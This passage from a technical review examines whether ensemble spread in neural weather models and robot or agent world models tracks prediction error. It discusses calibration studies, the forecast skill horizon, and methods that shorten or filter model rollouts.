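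The failure has little effect on present forecasts. After about two days, uncertainty grew at a similar rate in all the models, doubling roughly once a day. Selz and Craig had earlier estimated that the butterfly effect takes over only when starting errors shrink to about a tenth of their current size. They caution that it may already matter in rare situations, such as severe thunderstorms over North America.

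These experiments kept any random noise inside the models fixed. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) instead let four neural ensembles generate their own spread from a single date in June 2021. For weather patterns about 4,000 km across or larger, the spread matched that of ECMWF's physical ensemble within about 12 hours and then grew at the same rate. For patterns about 400 km across, three of the four started near the physical ensemble's level, but NeuralGCM's variance started more than ten times too small and never caught up. Injected noise can therefore supply spread that the model wouldn't develop by itself, but only at the scales where training has shaped it.

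Learned weather models can forecast well even when they miss the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny errors. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute both facts to training data that leave out the smallest and fastest motions. In a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on the full data reproduced the effect, but their forecast errors were about seven times larger. On this account, a network can learn how small motions affect large ones on average without reproducing the rapid error growth of the small motions.

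Pangu-Weather seems to fit the pattern. Switching from the version with a 24-hour time step to the one with a 1-hour step made tiny errors grow faster but shortened useful forecasts from 9.3 days to 2.0. This is weaker evidence than the simplified atmosphere, because the 1-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, so its own mistakes have more chances to compound. In the simplified atmosphere, the researchers could also add the fast variables while keeping the time step the same.

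If the explanation is right, low sensitivity to the starting state can be a side effect of accurate prediction, and a small spread is a fault only when the error is larger than the spread. In that case, a developer also can't measure how sensitive a real system is by nudging the inputs of a learned model. For example, a robot with one wheel at the edge of a kerb may stay up or tip over depending on a few millimetres. A world model trained on coarse recordings could predict nearly the same outcome from every nudged position, and that agreement would be weak evidence about whether the robot will tip.

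## Does spread track prediction error in agents' world models?

No agent's world model has been checked against reality every day for thirty years, so the evidence comes from a handful of studies, mostly in simulators. In most of them, predictions with higher measured uncertainty tended to be less accurate. Few also checked whether the spread matched the size of the errors. In the most thorough check, on a model of a four-legged robot, the spread was far too small.

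### Ranking errors in simulated bodies

Lu and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of uncertainty measures with prediction error. They trained ensembles of seven networks on standard recordings of half-cheetah and hopper, two of the simulated bodies used to test MOPO and MOReL. They computed six measures of uncertainty from each ensemble's predictions and compared each measure with the squared error of the predicted next state, on two kinds of data.

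The "transferred" data were recordings of the same body under other policies. To get the "planned" data, Lu and colleagues trained policies inside the world model without a penalty and picked the five whose predicted return most exceeded their real return. They ran these policies in the model, set the simulator to each imagined state, took the same action there and compared the two next states. This measures the model's one-step error in states where a policy exploits the model's mistakes.

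The table gives rank correlations, with ordinary linear correlations in brackets.

| Measure | Half-cheetah, transferred | Half-cheetah, planned | Hopper, transferred | Hopper, planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 (0.55) | 0.58 (0.42) | 0.71 (0.41) | 0.73 (0.48) |
| Largest gap between two members (MOReL) | 0.79 (0.62) | 0.58 (0.52) | 0.77 (0.57) | 0.75 (0.55) |
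| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble's prediction | 0.82 (0.64) | 0.61 (0.52) | 0.79 (0.56) | 0.79 (0.55) |
| Variance of the whole ensemble's prediction | 0.82 (0.67) | 0.60 (0.49) | 0.79 (0.59) | 0.77 (0.55) |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 (0.14) | 0.04 (0.07) | 0.36 (0.12) | 0.50 (0.16) |
| Distance of one member's distribution from the others' | 0.03 (0.11) | −0.02 (0.06) | 0.11 (0.08) | 0.22 (0.10) |

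The first four measures ranked errors well on transferred data. On half-cheetah, they did much worse on the planned data, and the best fell from 0.82 to 0.61. On hopper, they did about as well on both kinds of data. An agent visits the states that its own policy leads to, so the planned data are the more relevant test for safety. With only two bodies and a different result for each, it is hard to say which is typical.

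MOPO's measure uses the noise that networks predict and ignores disagreement between them, yet it ranked errors nearly as well as MOReL's, which uses only disagreement. This is probably because these simulators have no randomness, so any noise a network predicts can only reflect its own errors. In environments with real noise, the two measures could rank errors differently.

These figures are correlations, so they don't test the scale of the uncertainty. That scale may have varied between datasets. When Lu and colleagues tuned the penalty for each dataset, the best weight on the ensemble's standard deviation was 4.5 for one hopper dataset and 37 for another. This is only indirect evidence, because they tuned other settings at the same time and the best weight also depends on the size of the rewards.

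Errors within a single rollout tended to come as sudden spikes, after which the predictions often recovered, so Lu and colleagues tested how well each measure picks out the steps with the largest errors. This test is slightly closer to what an alarm must do than a correlation is. For the top 1% of errors, the ensemble's standard deviation scored 0.93, meaning that it was higher at a random spike than at a random ordinary step 93% of the time.

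That is a good score, but spikes are rare. Suppose the values for spikes and ordinary steps each follow a normal distribution of the same width, spaced to give a score of 0.93. In 10,000 steps with 100 spikes, an alarm set to catch 90 of the spikes would also sound on about 2,100 ordinary steps.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

The measures were worse at recognising unfamiliar inputs than at recognising errors. When Lu and colleagues tested the measures on detecting the 10% of steps furthest from the training data, instead of the 10% with the largest errors, the score of the ensemble's standard deviation fell from 0.90 to 0.79. The model accurately predicted some imagined steps that were far from any recording, and was wrong about others that closely resembled the recordings. This is mostly good news for an agent that needs to know about errors, because a model may generalise correctly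 to situations that were not in its training data.

The distinction also changes how to read an apparent counterexample in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained agents in a maze, opened a door to a room that had been sealed during training, and tested whether various measures rose there. On this test, 0.5 is chance. An ensemble of separately trained copies of DreamerV3, a widely used latent world model, scored 0.21, so its disagreement was usually lower in the new room than in the familiar maze. Across four kinds of world model, seven of the nine ensemble scores were below chance.

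But the model's actual one-step error was an even worse sign of the new room, at 0.10 on DreamerV3. The model apparently predicted the new room's frames better than the familiar ones, perhaps because familiar walls surrounded it. Low disagreement there correctly reflected low error, but it would still have been a poor guide to dangers in the room that the predictions didn't cover.

In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) found that disagreement among ensemble members ranked errors close to the training data, but the ranking got worse further away. Adding a measure of closeness to the training data made the ranking worse in two tests on new groups of situations, while disagreement alone remained informative. So disagreement can remain informative under some changes of setting and weaken under others, and a good correlation on recorded behaviour doesn't show which will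 happen.

### A walking robot: right order, wrong size

The most detailed check of scale concerns RWM-U, the world model for real robots mentioned earlier. It penalises the reward by subtracting the standard deviation of its five members' predictions. Its developers reported that disagreement follows the trend of the error, but gave no coefficient. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the released model on the ten released episodes of a four-legged robot walking. Each episode lasts 20 seconds, at 50 steps per second, and appears to come from a simulator.

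Disagreement ranked errors very well. Over rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds, its rank correlation with total error was 0.90. Errors grow along a rollout, so a step counter would also rank them to some extent, but disagreement beat the counter at every horizon from eight steps on. In a comparison over 70 short stretches of walking, it also beat the size of the model's predicted movement, which, like the counter, needs no ensemble. Over whole trajectories, that advantage was clear for rank correlation but not for linear correlation.

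The spread was much too small relative to the actual errors. With a calibrated normal distribution, 68% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the prediction. For RWM-U at 100 steps, only 4.6% did. The table shows how many times wider the one-standard-deviation intervals would have to be to reach 68%.

| Horizon | Time ahead | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.02 s | 6.6 |
| 100 steps | 2 s | 31 |
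| 368 steps | 7.4 s | 42 |

A larger penalty weight could correct for spread that understates error by a constant factor, but here the factor grows more than sixfold with the horizon. The understatement at one step also matters, because the bound behind MOPO requires a penalty at least as large as the one-step error. Singh attributes the mismatch in scale to several causes.

#### Five members with one trunk

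RWM-U's five members share a single recurrent network, the trunk, which summarises the robot's recent history in a list of numbers. Each member has its own small network, called a head, that turns this summary into a prediction. Any two members have 89% of their parameters in common. This saves a lot of computation, but it limits what the members can disagree about.

A simplified version with linear heads shows why. Let $h^*$ be the correct summary and $W$ the correct way to read it, so the true outcome is $Wh^*$. The trunk produces $h = h^*+\delta$, where $\delta$ is its mistake, and head $m$ predicts $W_m h$. With $\bar W$ as the average of the heads, the error of the ensemble mean and the deviation of one member from that mean are

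$$\bar W h - W h^* = (\bar W - W)\,h^* + \bar W\delta \qquad\qquad W_m h-\bar W h = (W_m-\bar W)\,h$$

The term $\bar W\delta$ is a part of the error that all the models share, so it cancels out of every deviation and does not contribute to the spread.

Suppose the trunk's summary puts the robot's speed at 1.0 m/s when it is really 1.2 m/s. The heads predict that the robot will move 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 m in the next second. The spread is about 0.016 m and the error is 0.20 m, nearly 13 times as large. More heads would not help, because they would all use the same wrong speed.

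To measure how much sharing hurts, Singh trained new ensembles on the released data, some with a shared trunk and some with fully independent members. The second column of the table gives the actual squared error divided by the squared error that the spread implies, so a well-calibrated ensemble would score about 1. For the last column, each member predicted each step from its own earlier predictions.

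| Ensemble and test data | Squared error, actual over implied, at one step | One-sigma coverage at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, five members, 20 trajectories | 174 | 33% |
| Retrained, shared trunk, five members, 4 unseen trajectories | 7.6 | 46% |
| Retrained, independent, five members, 4 unseen trajectories | 2.6 | 60% |
| Retrained, shared trunk, five members, 20 unseen trajectories | not measured | 42% |
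| Retrained, independent, three members, 20 unseen trajectories | not measured | 48% |

Independent members reduced the ratio of error to spread at 100 steps by a factor of about 1.8 on the larger set of unseen trajectories, and coverage rose by six percentage points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, because the independent ensemble also had 3.5 times as many parameters. When Singh matched the number of parameters, the gain was about the same size but too uncertain to confirm.

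The shared trunk can't fully explain the low spread. The retrained ensembles with a shared trunk came much closer to the right scale than the released model, and even independent members had too little spread at one step. Part of the error probably arises because this type of model can't represent the robot exactly, a limitation that separately trained copies would share.

Plan2Explore's five networks share a large model in the same way. This is a reasonable way to save computation for an agent that seeks disagreement, because it mainly needs the spread to rank situations correctly, but it is much riskier for an agent that relies on the size of the spread.

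#### Feeding back the average

The released rollout that Singh tested also has a fault. After each step, it averages the five predictions and feeds the average back to every member, so all five start the next step from the same state and their earlier differences disappear. The spread at step 100 therefore reflects only the disagreement about that one step, while the error has accumulated over all 100.

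The remedy is to let each member follow its own predictions, as in one version of PETS. This raised the released model's coverage at 100 steps from 4.6% to 33%. It also closed about three quarters of the gap between spread and error on a logarithmic scale, which would turn a sixteenfold shortfall into a twofold one. Retrained ensembles gained about as much, whether or not they shared a trunk. The change is easy to code. Any test of a world model's spread should report which kind of rollout it used. Singh did not test the kind used in RWM-U's policy training, in which each simulated robot follows a single member.

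#### A loss that removes the noise term

Each member of RWM-U also predicts a standard deviation $\sigma$ for noise. The developers found that it stayed low and took this as a sign that the robot's surroundings have little randomness. Singh found a different reason in the code. During training, the model draws a random sample from its predicted distribution and pays the squared distance between the sample and the outcome $y$. With $\varepsilon$ as standard normal noise, the average cost is

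$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon-y)^2\big] = (\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$$

The loss is lowest at $\sigma = 0$, however noisy the data are. On artificial data with known noise, training with this loss gave a $\sigma$ 22 times too small, while the usual likelihood loss recovered the correct noise level.

RWM-U's penalty ignores $\sigma$, so this fault doesn't affect it. But the model could not supply the aleatoric term that an agent needs on a randomly wet floor. The cause resembles the one in the early neural weather ensembles, in that squared error does not reward a network for keeping any spread.

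#### How far the result reaches

Singh tested one robot with one gait on flat ground and trained no policy, so we don't know how the wrong scale would affect a robot that learns from RWM-U. The released files also don't record which data the model was trained on, so it may have been trained on the episodes that Singh used to test it. If so, the ratio of error to spread is probably larger on new data than Singh measured, because Singh's own models had a smaller ratio at 100 steps on data they had already seen.

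### One video model and its noise samples

Large video world models are expensive to train, so an ensemble of them is often out of reach. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, looked for warnings inside a single one. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on video from 200 simulated tasks, ranging from robot arms to Atari games. The model compresses each frame into a code. To predict the next code, it starts from random noise and refines it in stages, much as GenCast does for weather. They tested three signals:

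- the change in a predicted code when the model turns it into an image and compresses that image again
- how much the prediction still moves during the later stages of refinement
- the variance of predictions that start from different random noise, which they call inter-seed variance

Each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality over 9,000 unseen 24-frame sequences, so a higher signal went with a worse rollout.

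"Inter-seed variance" here is the variance across different noise samples passed through one network, whereas in most work on ensembles different seeds mean separately trained networks. It therefore reflects that one network's uncertainty. If the network has learned something wrong with high confidence, every sample will be wrong in the same way. Even a perfectly trained model would produce varied samples wherever the outcome is really random, although Hansen and Wang describe this variance as epistemic uncertainty.

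All three signals rose whenever a lot was moving on the screen, so they needed another correction before they worked well. Hansen and Wang divided each by the average amount of motion in the task, but this could make the signals correlate with the rollouts' scores even if the original signals carried no information. Each score measured how much closer a rollout came to the real video than repeating the last frame did. In a nearly still scene, repeating the last frame is hard to beat, so the score tends to be low, and dividing by a small amount of motion also makes the signal high.

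The paper's baselines suggest that this matters. The table shows how well each measure detected two kinds of failure, where 0.5 is chance.

| Measure | Rollout no better than repeating the last frame | Model ignores the action |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-seed variance, divided by motion | 0.934 | 0.873 |
| Refinement signal, divided by motion | 0.939 | 0.868 |
| Refinement signal, not divided | 0.854 | 0.752 |
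| Motion alone | 0.927 | 0.803 |

For the first kind of failure, motion alone did almost as well as the full signals, so the second kind is better evidence that the signals add something beyond motion. The second kind is also serious for a planner, because a model that ignores the action predicts the same future for a safe action and a dangerous one.

The first signal, the change on recompression, also rose with real novelty, averaging 1.3 on ten tasks from the training set and 3.9 on ten new ones, where the predictions were far worse than repeating the last frame. Like Lu and colleagues' correlations, this comparison tests only whether a higher signal goes with a larger error, because none of the signals predicts the size of an error.

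Nobody seems to have published a test of whether disagreement among several models tracks their errors when language-model agents simulate the results of their actions. The closest is *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which a model predicts what a machine-learning program will print without running it. The model's predictions were right more often when its confidence was higher, but this is one model's confidence, not disagreement among several. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, finds no simple way yet to estimate uncertainty about what tools and users will send back.

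### Set beside the weather record

Rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.9 are much higher than the 0.3 to 0.6 common for weather ensembles, probably mostly because researchers measured them differently. Weather studies usually correlate spread with the error in one quantity at a fixed lead time. Singh pooled early and late steps of a rollout, and Hansen and Wang pooled 200 tasks. Pooling mixes easy cases with hard ones, which raises the correlation even for the same ensemble.

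Summing errors over many quantities also raises the limit on the correlation between spread and error, because much of the random variation in single errors averages out. Singh's total covers 45 quantities. If their errors were independent, a perfect ensemble with $b=0.3$, at the low end for weather, would have a linear correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.36 for a single quantity. The joints of a walking robot move together, so their errors are not independent, and the real limit lies between these two values.

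One of Singh's controls allows a fairer comparison with weather forecasts. At 368 steps, the linear correlation between disagreement and error was 0.61. Holding the trajectory and the step constant reduced it to 0.42, about the same as the 0.43 Roulston found for weather four days ahead. The two figures still measure different things, but they aren't evidence that robots' ensembles rank errors better than weather ensembles do.

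The difference in scale is harder to explain away. The regional ensemble in China, one of the more overconfident weather ensembles, had errors 1.4 to 1.9 times its spread. The square roots of Singh's one-step ratios are comparable figures: about 13 for the released model, 2.8 for the retrained ensemble with a shared trunk, and 1.6 for independent members. The independent ensemble was about as overconfident as a poor weather ensemble, although this rests on four trajectories. The released model was far more overconfident than either.

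Ensembles of world models can also overestimate their uncertainty. In *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024) tested ensembles on unseen parts of the hopper recordings used for training and found that the total predicted variance was too large. Their explanation is that each member's own variance already covered its error, so adding the disagreement between members counted part of the uncertainty twice. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) reports that an ensemble passed a standard calibration test in a simulated navigation task. Both results concern the full predicted distribution, whereas Singh's concern the spread alone.

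None of these ensembles is trained to make the spread among its members match their prediction error. Members tend to disagree more where the data are less informative, which is enough to rank predictions by reliability, but the size of the disagreement is an incidental result of the design. Weather services adjusted their perturbations for decades by comparing spread with error, and the newest neural weather models are trained on a score that rewards the right spread. Developers of world models could do either, at least for situations they can record.

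There is little evidence on how much an agent's performance suffers when the spread is too large or too small for the actual error. Benechehab and colleagues trained agents with three kinds of world model and tuned the penalty for each. On one hopper dataset, agents scored 67 with the best-calibrated model, 33 with the second-best, and 14 with the ensemble, which had the worst calibration. On another dataset the ensemble again had the worst calibration, but its agent scored 32, compared with 31 for the best-calibrated model and 18 for the second-best.

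## How far ahead does the warning hold?

In weather forecasting, the spread among forecasts becomes much less useful for telling good forecasts from bad ones after about two weeks, because by then almost every forecast is as uncertain as a guess from past records. In one widely used type of latent world model, the spread can shrink during a rollout while the error keeps growing. Developers have responded mainly by keeping rollouts short or stopping them when disagreement rises.

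### How errors grow and level off

In 1963, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three simple equations for the motion of heated air, in which two almost identical starting states soon lead to completely different motion. Mathematicians call such systems chaotic. Small errors in a chaotic system multiply at a roughly constant rate, but they can't grow forever, because the forecast and the real weather both stay within the range of possible weather. If $q$ is the typical error as a share of its ceiling, a simple equation describes both phases:

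$$\frac{dq}{dt}=a\,q\,(1-q)$$

The rate $a$ sets how fast small errors double. Lorenz estimated in 1982 that they doubled about every two days in ECMWF's forecasts. The table uses this rate for two forecasts, one starting with twice the error of the other.

| Days ahead | Easier forecast | Harder forecast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% of ceiling | 4% of ceiling | 2.0 |
| 6 | 14% | 25% | 1.8 |
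| 10 | 40% | 57% | 1.4 |
| 14 | 72% | 84% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 95% | 98% | 1.02 |

The spread of a perfect ensemble would follow the same figures. An alarm could tell the two forecasts apart on day 6 but not on day 20, when both have nearly the maximum spread.

The ceiling follows from the variance of the weather itself. Once a forecast has lost all connection with the outcome, the two are independent draws from the weather's long-run distribution, with variance $\sigma_c^2$. The expected squared errors are then

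$$\text{single forecast: } 2\sigma_c^2 \qquad\qquad \text{mean of } M \text{ members: } \Big(1+\frac1M\Big)\sigma_c^2$$

The spread levels off at $\sigma_c$, so it still matches the error after the usual correction for ensemble size. The ensemble is perfectly calibrated at this stage, but its spread is the same for every forecast and has zero correlation with the error.

In the simple equation, halving the starting error always gains about two more days, so better observations could extend forecasts indefinitely. Lorenz showed in 1969 why the butterfly effect may rule this out. If motions of half the size pass their errors on to the next larger size in 0.63 of the time, as theory predicts for the smaller weather systems, the total time is

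$$T\,(1+0.63+0.40+0.25+\dots)\approx 2.7\,T$$

where $T$ is the time the last and largest step takes. The sum stays finite however small the first error is. For one version of his model, Lorenz put the limit at 16.8 days.

### The forecast skill horizon

Buizza and Leutbecher measured the limit for real forecasts in *The Forecast Skill Horizon* (2015). They defined the horizon as the lead time at which an ensemble stops beating a climatological forecast, which is the distribution of past weather for the same place and season. The ensemble had to beat climatology by a statistically significant margin on the CRPS, averaged over a large region. They tested 107 of ECMWF's 51-member forecasts from July 2012 to July 2013, each running to 32 days, after removing the average bias.

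For local values at a single moment, the horizon was generally 16 to 23 days. The table gives examples in days. "Local" means a resolution of about 170 km, and "very large patterns" means only features of about 3,000 km or more.

| Quantity and region | Local, one moment | Local, 8-day average | Very large patterns, one moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure patterns 5 km up, north of 20°N | 21 | 26 | 23 |
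| Temperature 1.5 km up, north of 20°N | 23 | over 28 | over 32 |
| East–west wind 1.5 km up, north of 20°N | 17 | 23 | 27.5 |
| Temperature 1.5 km up, tropics | 22 | over 28 | 26.5 |

Averaging removes the small, fast changes that become unpredictable first. Overall, each extra day of averaging added about half a day to the horizon. Slower parts of the system, such as the ocean, also still influence the weather after the details of individual storms become unpredictable.

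The horizon depends on the test as well as the atmosphere. Removing the bias lengthened it from 12.5 to 22 days for local temperature in the tropics. When Buizza and Leutbecher used 28 forecasts instead of 107, the horizon for northern pressure patterns fell to 18.5 days, because a small advantage is harder to confirm with fewer cases. They also acknowledge that few users could benefit from the tiny advantage that remains near the horizon.

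A developer could measure the same limit for a world model by comparing its ensemble's predictions at each step of a rollout with states drawn at random from the recordings. After the ensemble stops doing better than the random states, the rest of the rollout is no use to a planner. But this horizon depends on the whole forecast, so an ensemble can beat the random states because its mean is informative, even if its spread hardly varies from one forecast to another.

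### Does spread still vary usefully after two weeks?

*A spread-versus-error framework to reliably quantify the potential for subseasonal windows* (Rupp, Spaeth and Birner, 2026) tested the spread at 14 to 46 days ahead, using ECMWF's winter forecasts from late 2015 to early 2025 of pressure patterns near the ground. At a point in northern Europe, average spread rose until about day 14 and then stayed roughly constant, as the theory predicts, but the spread of individual forecasts still varied around that level.

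A binned comparison of squared error against variance tested whether this variation in spread was informative. The slope is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if differences in spread carry no information. With 50 members, the slope was 0.62 at the point in northern Europe and close to zero in parts of eastern Canada. Using 100 members didn't make the Canadian spread informative.

Rupp and colleagues attribute the difference to slow influences that make some periods more predictable than others. When the winter vortex high above the Arctic breaks down, for example, the Atlantic storm track shifts south and forecasts for northern Europe become less uncertain. Eastern Canada seems to lack an influence as strong as this. A low slope there doesn't necessarily mean the model is faulty, because if the true uncertainty hardly changes, most of the variation in measured spread is sampling noise.

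Spread can therefore remain informative after errors have levelled off, provided that something slow changes the level. Averaging over time helped to reveal this change. With averaging, ten-member ensembles did about as well as larger ones, because the members' deviations change from day to day and each day adds fresh samples. Averaging would help a five-member ensemble of world models less if each member kept making the same mistake throughout the rollout.

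### Rollouts that drift back to the familiar

Whether disagreement among learned models grows with their error depends on the kind of model. In models that predict physical state variables, such as joint angles and speeds, both tend to grow along a rollout, but they can grow at different rates, as the widening gap in RWM-U showed. When a rollout leaves the region covered by the data, it usually becomes erratic and the models disagree more.

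Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a different pattern in the latent world model used by the Dreamer family of agents. In simulation, they trained agents to swing up a pole on a cart and to make three different bodies run or hop, with five random seeds for each of the four tasks. Alongside each world model, they trained an ensemble of five networks to predict its next latent state, and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed.

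For each task and seed, they treated the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement as familiar and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar. They then ran 50-step rollouts in which the model received no new images. They added a decoder to turn the latent states into body positions, then compared these with the positions that the same actions produced in the simulator.

The error grew in rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. Disagreement stayed low in rollouts from familiar starts, while in those from unfamiliar starts it began high but soon fell to the same level. This held for two versions of the model, one with continuous and one with discrete latent states. Berger and colleagues propose that the model acts as an attractor, drawing rollouts towards states that are common in its training data even where the real body would go elsewhere.

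A made-up example shows how this can make a warning fail. A walking robot leans 5° too far. The lean actually grows by 20% per step, but all members predict that it will roughly halve, because most of the recordings they learned from show normal walking. Suppose the spread of their predictions is 10% of the lean they start from.

| Step | Real lean | Imagined lean | Error | Spread of the next prediction |
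|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0° | 5.0° | 0° | 0.50° |
| 1 | 6.0° | 2.5° | 3.5° | 0.25° |
| 3 | 8.6° | 0.6° | 8.0° | 0.06° |
| 5 | 12.4° | 0.2° | 12.3° | 0.02° |

The ensemble members agree most when the imagined robot is walking normally and the real one is about to fall. Summing the spread in their predictions along the rollout would help little, because the total never exceeds 1°.

The same mechanism could make a planner too optimistic. In rollouts from 1,000 random starts per training run, the model systematically predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. Berger and colleagues suggest that a trained agent collects most of its data while performing well, so familiar states are also rewarding ones. But the policy was trained inside the model, so it may have found actions whose rewards the model overestimates. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

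The evidence for the attractor is weaker than the evidence that disagreement and error diverge. The attractor appears in two-dimensional plots of the best training run for each task, and the paper calls these results "observations rather than definitive findings". The comparison with a model of physical states used only a simulated half-cheetah. The attractor may arise because the way these models learn to compress images biases them towards familiar states, but this is still a hypothesis.

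States picked for their extreme disagreement will usually lead to states with less, so some of the fall in disagreement would occur even without an attractor. This doesn't explain the result from familiar starting states, where the error grew without any sign of it in the disagreement, so an agent that relied on disagreement at each step would have missed it.

*Learning to Be Uncertain* (2026) trains an ensemble on video to predict frames at randomly chosen times ahead. The aim is to make the ensemble's uncertainty increase correctly as it predicts further ahead.

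### Many short rollouts instead of a few long ones

The simplest remedy is to stop predicting before errors build up. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, which trains a policy on many short model rollouts that branch off from states the agent has really visited. A task may take hundreds of steps, but the model only has to predict a few of them at a time.

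Their analysis bounds how far the return in these branched rollouts can exceed the real return. After collecting terms, the largest possible gap for rollouts of $k$ steps is

$$C(k)=\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\,\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}+k\,\epsilon_m\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data, and $\epsilon_m$ is the model's error per step under the new policy. Longer rollouts reduce the first term, because more of the behaviour comes from the new policy, but they increase the second. One more step tightens the bound only if

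$$\gamma^k\,\epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_m$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon_\pi=0.10$, the best rollout length is 69 steps for a model error of 0.05, 11 steps for 0.09, and zero for 0.10 or more. A fairly small change in accuracy can therefore determine whether long rollouts are worthwhile. Like MOReL's bound, this one is too loose to serve as a guarantee. At 69 steps and a maximum reward of 1, it allows a gap of about 1,690, far more than the range of possible returns.

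MBPO learned substantially faster than earlier methods with a world model and matched the final performance of the best methods without one. It sets the rollout length by a schedule fixed in advance, not by disagreement among the models in its ensemble, so the same length applies where the model is accurate and where it isn't.

### Stopping where the members disagree

Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, made rollout length depend on disagreement. Their method, MACURA, ends a rollout when the average pairwise difference between the ensemble members' predicted distributions passes a limit. The limit is the 95th percentile of disagreement one step away from real states, averaged over training so far and multiplied by a tunable factor, so it falls as the model improves.

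On standard simulated bodies, MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO, especially on the more complicated ones, and often ended with a better policy than the method without a world model. But on a simulated humanoid, learning became unstable when the limit was too loose, because the policy exploited the model's errors. A limit that was too strict also made learning unstable, probably because the remaining rollouts were too similar to one another. Replacing the measure of disagreement with one from an earlier method made training fail.

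A limit on each step doesn't bound the total error, since many small errors can add up. MACURA therefore also stops every rollout after ten steps. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Infoprop, which replaces this fixed cap with a running total.

Infoprop starts from a problem with PETS-style rollouts. Drawing each next state from a randomly chosen member adds the members' disagreement to the real noise, so the simulated states scatter too widely. Infoprop instead treats the drawn state as a distorted measurement of the real next state. For a single quantity with noise variance $\sigma_A^2$ and disagreement variance $\sigma_E^2$, the uncertainty that remains about the real state has variance

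$$\frac{\sigma_A^2\,\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

Infoprop converts the uncertainty remaining at each step into an amount of lost information, which is zero if the ensemble members agree exactly. It stops the rollout when a single step loses too much or when the total loss along the rollout is too large. It sets both limits from the losses on recorded data.

Infoprop allowed rollouts of up to 100 steps on the simulated hopper, compared with 11 for MBPO at the same stage of training. Its simulated data also stayed closer to the real data, although the published comparison shows only one of the hopper's state variables. Policies trained with Infoprop did as well as or better than MACURA's on several bodies, but learning was unstable on the humanoid.

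Infoprop assumes that the members' combined prediction has no systematic bias. In the leaning robot's case, all members share the bias, so the running total would stay low and the rollout would continue.

### Filtering a latent model's rollouts

MACURA and Infoprop use models of physical states, so their successes don't conflict with *Biased Dreams*. Frauenknecht and Trimpe worked on all three papers. The apparent conflict comes from *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, in which Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) filtered the rollouts of DreamerV3, a latent model of the kind that Berger and colleagues studied.

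As in Plan2Explore, five small networks predict the encoding of the next image, and the agent earns a reward for seeking the variance $u$ of their predictions. The new part is the filter. At imagined step $t$, it flags a state if

$$u > \mu_t + 2\sigma_t$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the recent mean and standard deviation of $u$ at that same step. It discards a rollout if at least a quarter of its states have flags.

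| Test | DreamerV3 | With filter and exploration reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on six simulated control tasks | 456.5 | 607.9 |
| Reward in simulated highway driving | 375 | 476 |
| Distance driven | 391 m | 502 m |
| Crash intensity (lower is better) | 2,449 | 3,064 |

Filtering alone also beat DreamerV3 on the driving task, so the exploration reward doesn't account for the whole gain. The full method's crash intensity was 25% higher, but the car also drove 28% further, so crash intensity per metre was almost unchanged. The filter helped the agent earn more reward without making its driving clearly safer.

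Liu and colleagues found that disagreement rose steadily with depth on all four benchmarks, whereas Berger and colleagues found that it stayed flat or fell. Several differences could explain this. Liu's agents had learned to seek disagreement, so their imagined actions would tend to lead towards it, while Berger's agents pursued only the task reward. Disagreement in Berger's unfamiliar rollouts also started extremely high, so it had more room to fall. The two ensembles also predicted different things, and Liu and colleagues report that the choice of what to predict affected performance.

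The filter could also work even if disagreement doesn't track the total error. It compares each state only with others at the same depth, so disagreement has to pick out the worst rollouts at that depth, and removing some of them is enough to improve training. DreamerV3 normally imagines 15 steps, so the filter discards a rollout only if it gets at least four flags. A rollout that starts somewhere unfamiliar and returns to familiar states within three steps would pass, however wrong it was.

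The two papers are therefore compatible, because disagreement can be good enough to clean up training data and still miss the growing error that a safety rule has to catch. One could test this directly by running Liu's filter on rollouts with known outcomes and counting how many of the worst ones it keeps.

The type of latent model may also matter. Hansen and Wang also describe rollouts that stay visually fluent while drifting from the true dynamics, but their warning signals still ranked rollouts well. Those signals come from a single video model of a different type, so the result does not confirm or refute the attractor in Dreamer.

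### Replanning, and harm that can't be undone

Frequent replanning reduces how far ahead predictions have to be right. An agent like PETS replans after every action, so a wrong prediction for step 20 does harm only if it leads to a bad first action. The agent can often correct later actions in time.

*Biased Dreams* shows how much new observations help. When the model received the real image at every step and predicted only the next one, its errors stayed small if it started somewhere familiar and shrank if it started somewhere unfamiliar. Its reward predictions were also accurate.

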